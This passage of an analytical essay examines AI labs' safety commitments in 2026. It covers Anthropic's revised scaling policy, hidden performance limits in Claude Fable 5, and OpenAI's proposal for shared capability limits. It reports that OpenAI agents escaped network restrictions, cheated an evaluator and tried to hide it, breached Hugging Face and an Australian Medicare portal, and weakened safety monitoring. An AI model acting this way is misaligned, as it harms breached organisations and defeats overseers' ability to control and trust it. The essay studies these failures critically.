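The study has limits. An AI model did the initial classification and Zhu alone reviewed it, although repeated runs of the model mostly agreed. Zhu also counted a change that both strengthened and weakened a commitment as a weakening, which raises the 75% figure. Most importantly, the study compares documents, so it can't show whether a company tested its models less carefully after a revision. Still, carelessness alone can't easily explain the gap between announced good news and announced bad news.

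California's SB 53 requires large developers that materially change their safety framework to publish the new version within 30 days and justify the change. The European Union's code of practice requires signatories to send their framework updates to regulators. Zhu wants companies to list every change as well, because a general justification can leave out the most important one. Even then, a company could weaken its promises without breaking the rules, as long as it did so openly.

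### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

Anthropic made its most controversial revision in public. Its original 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed that commitment. Anthropic cited competition and the lack of effective regulation as reasons, Firstpost reports.

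The new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), commits the company to regular risk reports, outside review of them and a roadmap for safety work. An appendix adds commitments that depend on competitors. In terms of the formula, Anthropic gave up a precaution and offered to make exposure more likely. Outside reviewers may now find a danger that the old policy would have left to the company's own judgment, but they can't point to a rule that requires Anthropic to stop.

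According to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word. Some concluded that no lab's safety commitments were worth anything. The reviewers for the July 2026 index, who found similar retreats at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, complained of a "moving goalpost" and urged Anthropic to reverse the change. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, still includes the appendix on competitors.

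Anthropic has a reasonable defense that doesn't depend on its rivals, because a promise it would abandon under pressure gives the public false comfort. Critics can answer that the promise was valuable because keeping it would have required sacrifices, and that Anthropic knew about its competitors when it made the promise.

If reputation enforced such promises, withdrawing the pause commitment should have hurt Anthropic. But the new policy took effect on the day of Hegseth's ultimatum, and Anthropic gained users that week for standing up to the Pentagon. Most of them had probably never heard of the commitment. Because the two events coincided, nobody can tell how the revision would have affected Anthropic's reputation in a quieter week.

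The index may be making companies more open. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, reports that five leading companies answered the institute's survey for the first time that year. Five of nine did so again in 2026, and Tegmark told Axios that the survey was already affecting discussions inside the companies. He runs the institute, so his word is weak evidence, but the survey answers are public. Four of the five companies that answered had also weakened their pause commitments, so more disclosure did not lead to firmer promises. All three companies with failing grades were among the four that did not respond. One of them, Mistral, objected that the index penalizes developers who publish their models so that customers can add their own safeguards.

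### OpenAI's agents and the Australian breach

Sometimes the company doesn't know about a hazard either. Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got around network restrictions and passed messages between runs that should have been separate. They cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. No human directed the individual steps. Rosenbacke and colleagues take this account from a scientific panel that the United Nations set up. OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorized traffic in May but understood what it meant only after an audit in July.

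Managers can't fear exposure of a risk they haven't recognized. Concern for reputation also gives them little reason to look for risks, since a company that finds one must then decide whether to admit it.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI reviewed billions of earlier training and test runs and found that one of its agents had broken into an Australian government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from almost 100 pages of official emails and texts. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get private data from one health agency, then hacked the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program, and retrieved both public and non-public files. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

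The breach took place on June 18 (June 19 in Australia), and OpenAI told the government on September 10. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) puts the delay at 84 days. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, so the company knew about it for about four weeks before telling the government. It then sent a short email to an inbox meant for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. Richard Marles, who was acting prime minister for part of September, had met Sam Altman earlier that month and said Altman did not mention the breach.

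The Australian government was slow too. Its cybersecurity staff took five days to confirm the vulnerability, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. The messages show that government staff also worried OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready.

*Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) reports Anthony Albanese's criticism of OpenAI's delay. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation before giving a detailed account, but conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Waiting is sensible when early details might be wrong, but the flaw in the portal was still there, and someone else could have used it while OpenAI was investigating.

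Still, OpenAI disclosed an intrusion that would probably have stayed hidden, since nobody in the Australian government seems to have noticed it in twelve weeks. A company that cared only about its reputation might have said nothing, although silence would have been risky after the Hugging Face breach drew attention to OpenAI's agents.

By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Later that month, ABC News reported, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had weakened its safety monitoring, and it admitted that it had no satisfying explanation. Publishing these reports is a visible change in conduct, but outsiders can't tell how many incidents OpenAI missed or left out.

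Counting published incidents is a poor way to compare companies, because a company that searches hard for incidents and reports them all will look worse than a rival that does neither. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn about a similar problem in medicine, where surgeons can keep their death rates down by refusing the sickest patients. In Australia, the breach's most lasting effect may be legal, as it has prompted a government taskforce and strengthened the case for the AI safety law that the government hopes to introduce in 2027. A reporting deadline in that law would apply even to companies that don't care what the public thinks.

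### The hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic had learned in June that disclosure can quickly bring punishment. It released Claude Fable 5 on June 9 with a 319-page system card, a document on the model's tests and safeguards. One paragraph revealed that the model would quietly give weaker help to people trying to build the most advanced language models. Willison (2026) quotes the paragraph at length and credits Jonathon Ready with drawing attention to it.

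Under the policy, software checked whether users were asking for help with work such as designing AI chips or building the systems that train large models. If they were, Anthropic could make the model perform worse by altering the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity or applying a small modification to the model. The user would still get an answer but would not be told about the change. Requests about hacking or biology, by contrast, visibly switched the user to a less capable model. Anthropic estimated that the hidden limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

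Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says the company limited such work because it did not want to speed up other developers who might build equally dangerous models with weaker safeguards. The company hid the limits because people can probe visible ones for weaknesses. Making visible limits robust would take time, while hidden ones could be narrower and so block fewer innocent requests.

Outrage began within hours. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, called the policy "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called it "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that labs use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for the research it was hindering elsewhere. According to Goldman, some safety experts who usually side with Anthropic also objected. The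 critics were reacting to the paragraph, because a researcher who received a weakened answer could not have recognized it.

Anthropic apologized and said it would make the limits visible. The updated system card of June 11 records the change, and the model now openly passes such requests to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 The System Card*, a review on the forum LessWrong, reports that the correction came less than 48 hours after release.

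Anthropic stopped hiding the restriction but kept it. Willison wanted the company to drop this kind of refusal altogether, and Howard's complaint about unequal access still applies. Users can verify part of the change because they see a notice when the model switches, but they still depend on what Anthropic publishes to learn of any other hidden limits.

The critics had good reason to object, because people who use a tool for research may draw the wrong conclusions from their experiments if they don't know when its performance is being deliberately limited. But the episode also shows how exposure can encourage companies to conceal their policies. Outsiders learned of this one only because Anthropic had described it, so a company that cared only about avoiding trouble might stop putting such policies in writing.

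Anthropic warned that the change might also block more harmless requests from other users by mistake. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that in August the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce such mistakes. It kept its restrictions on virology and toxicology, so it may have made the safeguards more precise rather than weaker. Even so, users' complaints tend to loosen safeguards, partly because users notice when a chatbot refuses a harmless question, but nobody notices an attack it helped prevent.

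### The resignations and statements of autumn 2026

AI researchers were already resigning with public warnings before the autumn. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reported that in one week of February 2026, a researcher left Anthropic, another left OpenAI, and news broke that OpenAI had dismantled its mission alignment team. OpenAI had created the team to help ensure that very advanced AI would benefit everyone.

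The September resignation drew more attention. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic and said the labs were "gambling with our lives" by racing toward systems that improve themselves. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's stress tests of whether its models behave as intended, stayed, but he put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe.

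Days after Coxon resigned, Dario Amodei wrote that the industry must improve its most advanced models more slowly. He promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic. Altman agreed and promised the same. Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right, and Demis Hassabis supported the direction but said the details needed work.

Judging by the order of events, Coxon's resignation may have pushed Amodei to speak. But OpenAI had already disclosed its agents' break-ins, and a plan to bring outsiders into a company usually takes more than a few days to prepare. The resignation may have affected when Amodei announced his plan more than what he offered.

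In early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, also left and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when it needed to. Robinson's job let him see OpenAI's safety work better than almost any outsider can, so the public can't easily check his judgment or the company's reply.

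On November 24, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer thought their strongest internal models were safe to release. The companies had reportedly struggled to contain or control these models in internal tests. OpenAI said new safety requirements might slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, but also that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

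If the report is accurate, the public learned of a hidden hazard without a disaster, which is what supporters of reputational pressure hope for. But most readers learned only that something was wrong, not which models the employees meant or what had happened in the tests, so they can't make a precise demand like the one Google's employees made over Maven.

| Statement | What has changed so far | What would confirm it |
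|---|---|---|
| Amodei and Altman promise evaluators employee-level access | An announced change | Evaluators who say what they can see and are free to criticize it |
| OpenAI admits it should have told Australia sooner | It has published other incidents, but they don't show how fast it now warns victims | The dates of its next discovery and its next warning |
| OpenAI and Anthropic say they may slow or hold back releases | A possibility, with no commitment | A finished model that a company withholds and lets outsiders examine |
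| OpenAI proposes shared limits | Anthropic has published figures on the suggested measure | A limit that several labs accept and someone else checks |

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a useful standard for such statements. They want every company to name the person who can stop a dangerous system, and to give a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a way of stopping the system that the company has used or tested. They point out that evaluators can warn and publish but can't stop anything. Giving evaluators employee-level access would make exposure more likely, but the company would still decide whether to stop the system.

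### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

On November 30 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI labs agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. A lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026).

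The proposal deals with one of the formula's main weaknesses, because a careful lab does not lose customers to a careless one if every leading lab stops at the same point. But it depends on every leading lab agreeing. The Future of Life Institute had already criticized Anthropic and OpenAI for attaching a similar condition to their earlier endorsements of a pause. Both companies would pause only if well-funded rivals in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under terms that everyone could verify, and neither offered to go first.

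A shared limit also requires an agreed way to measure it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means the model is, on average, as unsure of what comes next as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. A lower perplexity means better predictions, and an outsider with access to the model could check the figure.

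On December 4 Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI. This was a small step forward, since rivals had no obligation to respond. He also argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit based on it would encourage labs to rely more on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success at tasks. A lab could then meet the limit while its models became better at hacking, persuasion or AI research.
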